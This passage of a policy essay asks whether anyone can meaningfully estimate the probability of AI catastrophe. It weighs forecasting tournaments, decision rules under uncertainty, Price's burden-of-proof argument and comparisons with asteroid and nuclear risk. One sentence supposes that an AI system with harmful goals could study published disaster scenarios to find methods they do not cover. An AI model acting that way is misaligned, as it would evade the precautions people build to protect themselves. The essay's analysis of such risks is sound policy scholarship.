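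Forecasting tournaments do little to help check estimates of AI catastrophe. The Good Judgment Project asked only hundreds of questions, and its organisers avoided those with very unlikely answers. A new tournament could ask about 1,400 unlikely events, such as whether a particular prime minister will resign this week. The results would show who tends to exaggerate small risks, but a forecaster could do well and still misjudge the risk of an AI catastrophe.

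A closer test would need more than 1,000 separate dangers from new technologies, each of which could have killed everyone. We know of only a handful, and if 1,100 such dangers had an average probability of 0.5%, we would not expect to survive them all. The two imaginary forecasters know every true probability and differ only in the floor, so real forecasters would do worse. Narayanan and Kapoor's arithmetic is therefore wrong for tournaments, but step 6 still holds because the comparable events do not exist.

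### Forecasts that help governments

An employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus replied that forecasts can inform policy even when there is no clear reference class, as with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade before 2023. They raised this to 45% by 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. In the same period, some commentators wrote that Russia probably or certainly would not invade. The forecasts would have given a minister better warning than those articles.

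This is a good argument for using forecasts in foreign policy, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept. It is weaker for AI catastrophe, because Metaculus users had forecast many other political events, and everyone could see within three months whether they were right about this one.

The employee also argued that estimates show how people would respond to new evidence. Suppose a sceptic gives AI catastrophe a one in a million chance and an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the national power grid for a day a 1% chance. A worried person gives the catastrophe 10% and the cyberattack 80%. If the attack happens, under Bayes' rule the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe can rise by a factor of up to 100, to 1 in 10,000. The worried person's can rise only to 12.5%, because she already expected the attack. A government that knew all four numbers could work out in advance how far the attack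 could justify raising each person's estimate.

Events that would bring the two sides close together are hard to find. After the 2022 tournament, its organisers asked worried and sceptical forecasters to look for questions whose answers would show who was right. The typical pair were 22.7 percentage points apart on the chance of an AI catastrophe. By the organisers' measure, the answer to one of the best questions, due in 2030, would narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many of these disagreements came from general worldviews that had little to do with AI.

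Still, forecasts of smaller developments could be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor want more forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and military spending, and think success in forecasting such milestones is evidence of future success. They warn that a forecast's meaning depends on how the question is worded. When they wrote, over 1,300 Metaculus users had given a combined 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. They agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A legislator who read only the headline would have thought the forecast meant far more.

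### Uncertainty about the effects of restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can reliably estimate the risk of extinction from AI, but they also write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). One reader replied in the comments that the uncertainty applies to this claim too. Without past cases or a theory, it is hard to see how they can know that restrictions would make extinction more likely.

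The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology* argues that restricting powerful AI to a few companies or governments creates single points of failure. The knowledge needed to build such systems is already widespread, so a ban might hold back the people building defences without stopping criminals. These arguments are sensible, but people who favour restrictions also have arguments. Neither side can point to similar past cases that show how restrictions affect the risk of extinction.

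Narayanan and Kapoor could drop the claim that restrictions increase the risk and say only that nobody has justified restrictions. That would be consistent with their scepticism, but it would leave open the possibility that restrictions are worthwhile, and a government has to decide while it waits for better evidence. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* asks philosophers who dismiss AI risk whether they think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore a risk that isn't negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they don't know how large the risk is, but in their advice they seem to assume that it is small.

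This is clearest in their advice on openly released AI models. Their 2025 paper tells policymakers to prefer robust policies, which remain helpful or at least harmless if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They concede that promoting open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so the policy would not be robust if such an AI were possible. They still recommend pursuing it cautiously for now. That may be the right decision, but it makes sense only if superintelligence is unlikely enough, or far enough away, for the benefits to outweigh the danger, which is a rough judgement of probability even though they give no number.

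Another reader raised a difficulty for both sides. To judge how much a restriction would reduce the risk, a government has to compare two futures. For climate change, economists can describe a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. A future in which nobody tries to make AI safe is much harder to describe, because companies already want their products to do what customers ask. An estimate of the risk without any safety work would therefore describe a world that nobody expects. A government could instead compare the risk under present laws with the risk under a proposed law, which is a clearer question but no easier to answer.

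### What governments owe the people they restrict

Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise would matter even if the estimates were accurate. A woman who has predicted earthquakes correctly 200 times, but cannot explain how, might say that there is a 90% chance of a severe one tomorrow. If the government then ordered people to leave the city, it couldn't explain why the earthquake would happen, but it could give them a good reason to believe her. So a government does not always have to explain how a forecaster reached an estimate, provided it can show that the forecaster is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this, since they treat a track record as a possible justification. They object that forecasters of AI catastrophe can offer neither a relevant record nor a convincing explanation.

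If every estimate of AI catastrophe is worthless, a government can't justify a restriction by citing a 10% chance of extinction, though it might have other reasons for the restriction. One commenter asked what we would do if we learned from a very reliable source that aliens would reach the Earth in 20 years. We would have no past cases and no theory of how aliens behave, but we would hardly conclude that there was nothing to prepare for. Another commenter imagined that the aliens had landed, and thought that people would expect governments to keep the aliens apart from the population until we understood them better. Such a quarantine would restrict people's freedom because of our ignorance, without any estimate of the danger.

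The comparison is imperfect because everyone in these stories knows that the aliens exist, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligent AI and people disagree about whether anyone can do so soon. But the examples show that a government can sometimes justify a policy with facts that most people accept, even if they disagree about the probability of disaster. *Radical Optionality* tries to make this kind of case for AI policy. It assumes that there is "a real possibility" of transformative AI within about ten years, that there is significant uncertainty about how to govern it, and that it will eventually need some governance. It also assumes that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks, so an optimist could accept its case for preparing.

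In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also by Kapoor and Narayanan, argued that a policy needs an unusually strong case if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger the case it needs. The table shows how Kapoor and Narayanan judge several policies.

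| Policy | Who has to change what they do | Narayanan and Kapoor's view |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding for research on AI risks | Nobody directly | Support |
| Duties to report accidents and disclose information | AI developers | Support |
| Controls on chip exports | Chip companies and foreign buyers | Modest, and open to reasonable disagreement |
| Licences for powerful models, or bans on open release | Developers and everyone who uses their models | Oppose |

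This sliding scale is more plausible than the 2024 principle that a government should not limit freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Taken literally, that principle would prevent a government from requiring companies to report accidents if some reasonable people thought AI was harmless. On the sliding scale, weak evidence can justify a mild duty but not a ban, and a government can move from one to the other as evidence accumulates. The scale doesn't specify how much evidence a ban would need.

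Narayanan and Kapoor offer some evidence that people care whether laws are justified. A proposed AI safety law in California brought many of its opponents together, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that the scholars in this group often felt the government was exceeding its authority. The supporters' reasons had convinced only people who already shared their assumptions. This shows that poorly justified laws can provoke resistance, which a government should take into account. But people also resist well-justified laws, so resistance alone can't show that a law is illegitimate.

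Public spending seems to need less justification than restrictions. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, their follow-up to the 2026 repost, Narayanan and Kapoor accept expected-utility calculations for biological risks but reject them for extinction caused by AI. They cite a 2019 report which warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. That is a very small loss even for a taxpayer who thinks the danger is exaggerated. A company that had to stop developing its main product would lose far more, and could reasonably ask for better evidence.

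The people exposed to a risk can ask for reasons too. Véliz points out that the people who carry most of the risk from AI do not make the decisions, and compares technology executives to the bankers who gambled with other people's money before the 2008 financial crisis. A government can restrict an executive without violating the liberal principle if he cannot reasonably reject a rule that protects others from him. Whether he can reasonably reject it depends on how dangerous his product is. Nobody can estimate that danger well, so the answer depends largely on whether he has to show that the product is safe or the government has to show that it is not.

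## How to decide when no probability is agreed

A government that cannot settle on a probability of AI catastrophe still has to choose a policy, even if it chooses to leave AI companies alone. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) concluded that "we should take the plunge" and let AI development go ahead. He wrote that nobody at the start of printing or the fossil fuel era had any real idea of the changes ahead, and that nobody can foresee AI's longer-term effects either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely.

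### From uncertainty to safety

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had inferred "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". Suppose astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what it would do, and that would not reassure us.

To connect Cowen's premise to his conclusion, Alexander suggested that Cowen might have meant that extinction is only one of many possibilities. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus, and if we list 100 such possibilities, the chance that they kill us seems to be only 1%. But anyone can lower that figure by inventing more possibilities, just as the chance of a treaty changed with how people divided up the possibilities. The number of scenarios that end badly also matters. If there are 100 scenarios with a 1% chance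 each, and humanity dies out in 40 of them, the risk of extinction is 40%, even though each one is unlikely.

Cowen may instead have meant that we should assume there is no danger until someone proves there is. Alexander compares this to doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, before anyone had studied whether it could. He also considers the argument that the base rate of inventions that kill everyone is low, and answers it with a competing base rate.

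Cowen has a better argument, in a part of the essay that Alexander did not quote. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land safely. He answers that we cannot stay on the ground, because there is "no 'ongoing stasis' option". Most Americans alive today have only ever lived in relative safety, without radical technological change, and he expects this to end soon whatever they decide about AI. If every option leads somewhere unknown, he would rather take the one that offers cheap intelligence, help with other existential risks, and a longer period of American leadership.

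If we are equally ignorant about where every option leads, that ignorance is no reason to reject any one of them. But the options may still differ in ways we can judge. Someone who has to leave an airfield before it floods can still ask which planes have passed an inspection. Companies can develop AI faster or slower, with more testing or less. Cowen himself supports alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it. Extinction is also permanent, whereas a country that slows down too much can speed up again later, though it may have lost ground to its rivals.

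Cowen is also less agnostic than he claims. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably in the long run, and he doubts that any international cooperation is possible. If he can make these forecasts, other people can forecast harm, and we have to compare their reasons. He distrusts the pessimists because destruction is much easier to describe than a complicated future in which things work out, so people who discuss the subject for long enough tend to talk themselves into gloom. That could justify lowering their estimates, but we still wouldn't know by how much.

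Stopping work towards superintelligence has dangers too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the harms that could result if governments make the wrong decision about a treaty to halt this work. If they refuse to sign and the warnings are right, humanity dies out. If they sign, they may lose economic, scientific and medical benefits, and fall behind countries that stay out of the treaty or break it. Without an agreed probability, governments need some other rule for choosing between these dangers.

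### Ellsberg's urn

On Savage's theory, a rational person always acts as if she had a single probability for each event. Daniel Ellsberg's best-known challenge to this uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. In Econport's version, a player wins $100 if she bets on the colour drawn. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But given a choice between a bet that wins on red or yellow and a bet that wins on black or yellow, most prefer black or yellow, because they know it wins with 60 of the 90 balls.

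No single probability *b* of drawing black explains both choices. Someone who prefers the bet on red to the bet on black must think that *b* is less than 1/3. The bet on red or yellow loses only if black is drawn, so it wins with probability 1 − *b*. The bet on black or yellow wins with probability 2/3. Someone who prefers the bet on black or yellow must think that 2/3 is greater than 1 − *b*, which means that *b* is greater than 1/3.

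Savage's followers think these people have made a mistake, because yellow wins in both of the wider bets and so gives no reason to prefer either, which leaves the same choice between red and black as before. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) answered that many reasonable people do not wish to follow Savage's rules in such cases, and that their choices are deliberate and orderly.

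### Three rules for a range of probabilities

We can make sense of these choices by giving the player an imprecise probability instead of a single number. She knows only that the probability of black is between 0 and 2/3. The table shows each bet's average value at the two ends of that range.

| Bet | If there are no black balls | If there are 60 black balls | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $33 | $33 | $33 |
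| Black | $0 | $67 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $33 | $33 |
| Black or yellow | $67 | $67 | $67 |

In *Maxmin expected utility* (1989), the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a formal basis for choosing by the last column. Their rule is to calculate each option's expected utility under every probability in the range, then choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Someone who follows this rule prefers red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow, as most people do.

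The rule's main weakness is that the most pessimistic estimate alone can determine the decision. Suppose nine experts put the risk of a disaster at 1% and a tenth puts it at 50%. If the range includes all ten estimates, a government considering a precaution that reduces the risk will act as if the risk were 50%, and consulting 100 more experts who say 1% will make no difference. Officials could leave out the tenth expert, but they would have to explain why her estimate is worse than the others.

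A stricter rule prefers one option to another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the range. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice that passes this test "objectively rational", and one that passes Gilboa and Schmeidler's test "subjectively rational". Anyone who accepts the range has to accept a choice that passes the stricter test. But the stricter rule often can't rank the options. It can't rank red against black, for example, because red is better if there are few black balls and black is better if there are many. A government that did nothing whenever the rule couldn't rank its options would keep its present laws without any argument that they were better.

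Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, of the research organisation RAND, developed a more practical method called robust decision making. They described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), which *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) cites. Analysts simulate how a proposed policy would perform in many possible futures. They look for the conditions in which it fails, revise the policy, and test it again. They aim for a policy that does reasonably well in most of the futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one. They often measure failure by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a particular future than the best policy for that future. Mangin, Bluck and colleagues used the method in 2025 to evaluate British state support for nuclear power, in a study that *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026)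 cites.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives similar advice for AI. It recommends spending on things that would be valuable in many scenarios, such as safety research, standards for testing AI systems, and the means to monitor them. These would be useful whether human-level AI arrived in five years or thirty. But many of the preparations it recommends may not be ready on the shortest credible timelines, as the paper acknowledges.

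Analysts can show that a policy is robust only across the futures they test. Carpenter and colleagues think it is impossible to anticipate every way that AI could cause extreme harm, so a policy could pass every test and fail in a future that nobody included. If analysts add every strange future they can think of, every policy will fail in some of them. They then have to decide which futures to take seriously, and it is hard to see how they could do that without judging some to be more likely than others.

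### When the risk estimate matters

These rules are easier to compare with an example. Suppose a policy costs 0.1% of everything at stake, a catastrophe would destroy all of it, and the policy would cut the risk of catastrophe by a fifth. If the risk is *r*, the policy is worthwhile when

0.2*r* > 0.1%, or *r* > 0.5%.

Suppose that the estimates of *r* run from 0.25% to 12%, as they did for the middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. If the risk is 0.25%, the policy reduces it by 0.05 percentage points at a cost of 0.1 points, a net loss of 0.05. If the risk is 12%, the policy reduces it by 2.4 points, a net gain of 2.3. The estimates therefore do not settle whether to adopt the policy.

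The stricter rule gives no answer here. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule favours the policy, because at a risk of 12% the expected loss is 12% without the policy and 9.7% with it, including the policy's cost. Comparing regrets gives the same result, since adopting the policy could raise the expected loss by at most 0.05 percentage points, while rejecting it could raise the expected loss by as much as 2.3. But a legislator convinced that the true risk was 0.25% would have no reason to accept either argument.

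If the policy cost only 0.02% of what is at stake, it would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%. Every estimate is above that, so all three rules favour the policy and nobody needs to find out which estimate is best. Sunstein (2024) recommends this approach, which he calls breakeven analysis, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. In one of his examples, a cybersecurity regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should go ahead even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits will fall.

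So far, the example assumes that the policy works, but a restriction might drive development to less careful companies or countries and make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose the policy could raise the risk by as much as a tenth or cut it by as much as a fifth. The table shows its net benefit in percentage points, assuming the lower cost of 0.02%.

| Risk without the policy | Policy raises risk by 10% | Policy has no effect | Policy cuts risk by 20% |
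|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | −0.045 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| 12% | −1.22 | −0.02 | +2.38 |

The policy is a mistake throughout the first two columns of results and worthwhile throughout the last. Learning the policy's effect could therefore settle the decision, but learning the exact risk could not, because a higher risk mostly makes a good policy more valuable and a bad one more harmful.

The size of the risk has little effect on whether to support the policy. If the policy has a chance *q* of backfiring and raising the risk by 10%, and otherwise cuts it by 20%, then on average it cuts the risk by 20 − 30*q* per cent. The policy is worthwhile if *q* is below 40% when the risk is 0.25%, or below about 66% when the risk is 12%. At any risk between 0.25% and 12%, someone who thinks the policy has a 30% chance of backfiring should therefore support it, and someone who thinks the chance is 70% should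 oppose it. Only people who put the chance between 40% and 66% need to consider who is right about the risk.

If the policy might backfire, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule rejects it, because the worst expected loss is then 13.22% with the policy and still 12% without it. The rule had seemed to favour caution about AI, but in this case it favours caution about regulation instead. Comparing regrets still supports the policy, because the government's largest possible regret is 2.38 points if it rejects the policy and only 1.22 points if it adopts it.

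Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions probably increase existential risk therefore matters more for a policy like this than their doubts about the size of the risk. If the restriction would probably increase the risk, even people who are very worried about AI should oppose it.

### Worst cases in regulation

Breakeven analysis works only if regulators can put useful limits on the costs and benefits. Sunstein imagines a technology that might do no harm, do $900 billion of harm, or kill everyone, and whose benefits are just as uncertain. If nobody can assign probabilities to these outcomes, breakeven analysis can't help. He accepts Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty and thinks AI may be a case of uncertainty. He asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering.

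Economists such as Milton Friedman denied that people face uncertainty without probabilities, because their choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein replies that we could also work out probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but this does not show that the dogs know the real chances. In an example he takes from the philosopher Jon Elster, we could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would consider acting on it. Sunstein grants that complete uncertainty is rare in regulation, since officials can often say, for instance, that a risk is between 1% and 5%.

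When they can't, they may turn to the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule is cruder than Gilboa and Schmeidler's because it ignores probabilities altogether. It can't rank the bets on Ellsberg's urn, for example, because the worst outcome of every bet is the same: the player wins nothing.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example in which maximin seems right. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows how likely each outcome is. Most of us would take B. Following John Rawls, Gardiner thinks maximin is reasonable when we have no reliable probabilities, care little about what we could gain by taking the chance, and could hardly accept the worst outcome. He adds that the threat must be realistic, but as Sunstein points out, dismissing a threat as unrealistic already involves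 a judgement about its probability.

AI arguably meets the first and third conditions but clearly fails the second. Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. So Gardiner's argument does not support a ban on advanced AI, though it could support a precaution that gives up very little. Sunstein also notes that some older examples are less convincing now. Gardiner applied the argument to genetically modified crops, and Elster made a similar one about nuclear power.

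Maximin is also hard to follow when there is more than one danger. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser disasters, some of which have a 90% chance of happening. If it spent heavily to eliminate even one possible catastrophe, it might have nothing left to prevent the likely disasters.

He proposes that regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10, and another's from −6 to 15. Under maximin, regulators would choose the first. But the second looks better if the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial, and the first looks better if it is a matter of life and death. Regulators can often make this comparison without probabilities.

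Sunstein thinks no simple rule works in the hardest cases and people have to use their judgement. He thinks governments can reasonably take strong protective measures when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be unwise. He gives AI as an example. But he also wants regulators to consider the best possible outcomes, since a precaution can prevent a "miracle" as well as a disaster.

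The easiest policies to defend are those with almost no downside. Duke and Sunstein (2022), in *Freerolls and binds*, suggest that policymakers who lack information should use the idea of a freeroll, a poker term for a situation in which a player can win but cannot lose. Few AI policies have no downside at all, but a duty to report serious accidents comes close.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

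In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends the simpler principle that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He developed the piece from a preprint written with Matthew Connolly, after a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price argues that the editors could not have been certain enough that the worried scientists were wrong, without claiming to know that the scientists are right.

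The principle explains why different institutions tolerate different errors. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients, because missing a real heart attack could be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks that wrongly dismissing AI risk would be much worse than a false alarm, and that people who want to dismiss the risk should therefore carry most of the burden of proof.

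He illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather damaged its seals. Engineers had recommended a delay, and a NASA manager asked them whether he should wait until April. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster per launch, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA had to decide whether to launch without a large sample of launches to show which figure was right.

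For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests a much stricter standard. He offers the serious accident rate of commercial airlines, about one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. This seems too strict as a rule for banning technologies. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average, and a technology that cured a common cancer could save far more lives than that. But it is a reasonable standard for deciding which dangers to investigate, because an investigation sacrifices much less than a ban.

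Critics can object that the principle leads to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named and Bostrom developed. In Bostrom's version, a mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But if he gives the promise a one in a quadrillion chance of being true, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value whenever the promised reward is worth more than a quadrillion times as much as the wallet. Someone who always maximized expected value could therefore lose all her money to anyone who promised a large enough reward.

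If we ignore probabilities below some limit, we should apply the limit to the total risk of an outcome, not to each way it could happen. Suppose a reactor could melt down in 1,000 separate ways, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance. An engineer who ignored anything below 1 in 50,000 would ignore every one of them and call the reactor safe, even though the total risk of a meltdown is about 1%.

Price replies that Pascal's mugging is not relevant to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are nowhere near tiny. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, and people routinely insure their homes against smaller risks. This is a good answer to anyone who accepts those estimates, but it won't persuade someone who thinks they are thousands of times too high.

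The problem can also return when the stakes are very large. In the earlier example, the policy cost 0.1% of everything at stake and was worthwhile at any risk above 0.5%. Suppose someone also counts all the people who might live in the future, which makes the stakes 1,000 times larger but leaves the policy's cost the same. The cost is now 0.0001% of the total, and the policy is worthwhile at any risk above 1 in 200,000. If she counts enough future people, almost any precaution will seem worthwhile, however unlikely the danger. But she would also have to count those people as possible victims of any policy that backfired, so she cannot choose a policy from the size of the stakes alone.

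### Putting a price on imagined disasters

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose repeating their exercise many times, with writers inventing disasters and insurers pricing them. After each round, an agency would publish the scenario with a revised estimate of the total risk. It would keep commissioning new scenarios as long as the benefits exceeded the cost.

Their mathematics shows what an analyst misses if she studies only past events. Suppose underwriters give a scenario a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year and expect it to cause $50 billion of damage, an average of $100 million a year. If the analyst has probability π of thinking of it herself, she underestimates the yearly loss by an average of

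(1 − π) × yearly frequency × damage.

If π is 30%, that is $70 million a year. The calculation assumes that the underwriters' estimates are right, but as Carpenter and colleagues admit, nobody can check those estimates against a disaster that has not occurred.

A frightening scenario might push the estimated loss above the level at which a regulator would restrict AI, even if its events were almost impossible. Carpenter and colleagues think separate underwriters could prevent this, provided they become more sceptical as the scenarios become more extreme. If the underwriters are as anxious as the scenario writers, the process could do more harm than having no scenarios at all. Carpenter and colleagues also warn regulators against adopting the most restrictive policy just because someone has imagined the end of the world, which is roughly what maximin would require.

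The scenarios may be more useful for finding precautions than for estimating probabilities. In one of them, a terrorist uses AI to help design a nerve agent, makes it in someone else's laboratory and releases it on the New York subway. The AI company could watch for suspicious requests, laboratories could control access to their materials, and the police could warn transit systems. A city could decide that some of these measures were worth their cost without agreeing on the total risk from AI. Publishing the scenarios carries some danger, though, because criminals could learn from them, and an AI system with harmful goals could look for methods they don't cover.

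The proposal is better suited to attacks on a subway than to extinction. An insurer that covers terrorism loses money if it underestimates the risk of a car bomb, so it has good reason to estimate that risk carefully. But nobody would be left to claim on a policy against human extinction. An underwriter would therefore face no financial penalty for underestimating that risk, and regulators would have to judge her estimate by her reasoning, as they would anyone else's.

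## Whether AI is held to a different standard

An insurer can price the risk of an imaginary car bomb with very little data, and few people would call the figure meaningless. Many people who worry about AI suspect that they face a stricter standard, because sceptics accept rough probabilities for wars, elections and asteroids but ask for a reference class only for AI. This would be selective scepticism, which means demanding stronger evidence for one conclusion than for comparable ones. Sceptics can make the same accusation, so both sides need a fair way to check it.

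### A test for selective scepticism

In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), Scott Alexander imagines the philosopher Heraclitus, who thought that nobody could step into the same river twice, as a cattle rustler in the Old West. When a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that the cow has changed since the rancher bought it, so the rancher no longer owns it. Yet when he withdraws money from the bank, he expects the banker to treat him as the same man who deposited it. Alexander objects to Heraclitus applying the theory only to other people's property, not to the theory itself. Someone who believed it could give up property altogether, or could go on owning things while remembering that ownership rests on a simplification.

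Another of his examples is an official who judges economic research. The official rejects a study in favour of the minimum wage because its result could easily be due to chance. He rejects a stronger study because it shows only a correlation, and then a randomised trial because similar trials might have gone unpublished. But he accepts a study of six restaurants in Ohio that found a statistically insignificant effect in the other direction. Each of his objections is reasonable on its own, so an observer could detect his bias only by comparing how he treated the two sides.

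Alexander's test is to ask whether people would apply their argument to everything else. We can ask a sceptic who rejects a probability about AI to state her rule for doing so without mentioning AI, and then apply that rule to other risks. If it also rules out estimates she accepts, she has to give up those estimates, change the rule, or point to a difference between the cases.

Failing the test would show that the rule she stated is not her real reason. She could still be right about AI, just as the official might have been right about the minimum wage.

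### Five risks compared

| Risk | Similar past cases | Tested model | Graded forecasts | Depends on human choice | Official probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Thousands of smaller impacts | Yes | Yes, of asteroids' paths | Only if people try to deflect it | Yes |
| Nuclear war | One war in which a country used nuclear weapons | No | Very few | Mostly | Where feasible |
| Climate change | Records of past climates | Yes, for the effects of emissions | Yes, of temperatures | Emissions do | For the effects of emissions |
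| Elections | Many | Yes, based on polls | Many | Entirely | For foreign politics, in words |
| AI catastrophe | None that people agree on | No | Only of AI progress | Mostly | Where feasible |

A sceptic who rejects probabilities for anything that depends on human choice would have to reject election forecasts, and one who rejects them for anything unprecedented would have to reject estimates of the chance that an asteroid will end civilisation. A better rule is to reject a probability when there are no close past cases, no tested model and no graded forecasts of similar events. This rule allows probabilities for asteroid impacts, elections and much of climate science, but not for AI catastrophe. It also rules out, or nearly rules out, probabilities for nuclear war, so the best check on whether a sceptic is applying it selectively is whether she rejects those too.

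Many people give probabilities for nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to war at between one in three and one in two. Anyone who quotes that figure with approval but calls every estimate of AI catastrophe meaningless needs to explain why the two cases differ.

Some of the leading sceptics pass this check. Chugg contrasted asteroids with nuclear war in the same way that he contrasts them with AI, and would not give a figure for human extinction from any cause. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call asteroid impact an exception among existential risks and say that the methods used to assess it do not carry over to the others. They would be inconsistent if they let governments restrict people because of an estimated probability of nuclear war. Governments do restrict the sale of uranium, but they can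 justify this without a probability, since everyone knows that nuclear weapons exist and that two of them destroyed cities. Superintelligent AI is different because nobody has built it. However, the past use of nuclear weapons shows what a nuclear war would be like, not how likely one is.

The woman with the umbrella may find the test harder. If she accepts a 60% chance that a president will win re-election, she accepts a probability for a collective choice, so she can't reject one for the AI treaty merely because governments will decide it. Ordinary people seem willing to give such figures when asked. In a GovAI survey, Americans on average put the likelihood of a failure to address climate change at 56%, and of a failure of regional or global governance at 55%. They did not treat the question as absurd, though answering it doesn't commit them to thinking that the number means much.

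The US Congress also asked for an assessment of AI alongside asteroids, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, according to AEI, a think tank in Washington. The resulting report, RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, covers all of these and gives likelihoods "where feasible". That condition is fair if the assessors apply it equally to every danger.

### Why asteroids are different

Asteroids deserve their special treatment because scientists can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts. They know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often impacts larger than any on record will occur. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe, using data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how much dust would darken the skies for long enough to ruin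 agriculture.

Extending a pattern can go badly wrong, as titotal's estimate for terrorism showed. Astronomers can check their estimates independently by looking for large asteroids, and they have already found most of those near the Earth that are more than a kilometre across. Nobody can count future terrorist attacks or misaligned AI systems by observing them in advance.

Astronomers can also revise their figures quickly. In February 2025, NASA estimated a 3.1% chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032, and within days new observations had reduced the estimate to almost zero. Like any figure for AI, this was the probability of a single event, but people could reasonably trust it more because they knew how astronomers had calculated it and what would change it.

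Astronomers can also leave human action out of their estimates, but a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI forecasters can't, because AI exists only if people build it.

### How official bodies express likelihood

Intelligence agencies have estimated the likelihood of human choices for decades. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls an American report of March 1951 that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent, who had helped write the report, what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which shocked the official, who had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

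Kent thought the answer might have been unknowable in March 1951, because the Soviet leaders might not yet have made up their minds. He still thought his job was to judge how likely they were to attack. He concluded from the spread of figures that the words had hidden a disagreement, not that the estimate was worthless, and he drew up a table linking each phrase to a range of percentages.

Sceptics about AI can fairly reply that AI experts disagree even more than Kent's colleagues did. The estimates of Kent's colleagues ranged from 20% to 80%, a 16-fold difference in odds. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, about a 54-fold difference in odds, and the other half were further apart. Kent's colleagues had also studied the same reports about the same armies. Still, if disagreement alone made a probability meaningless, much Cold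 War intelligence would have been meaningless too.

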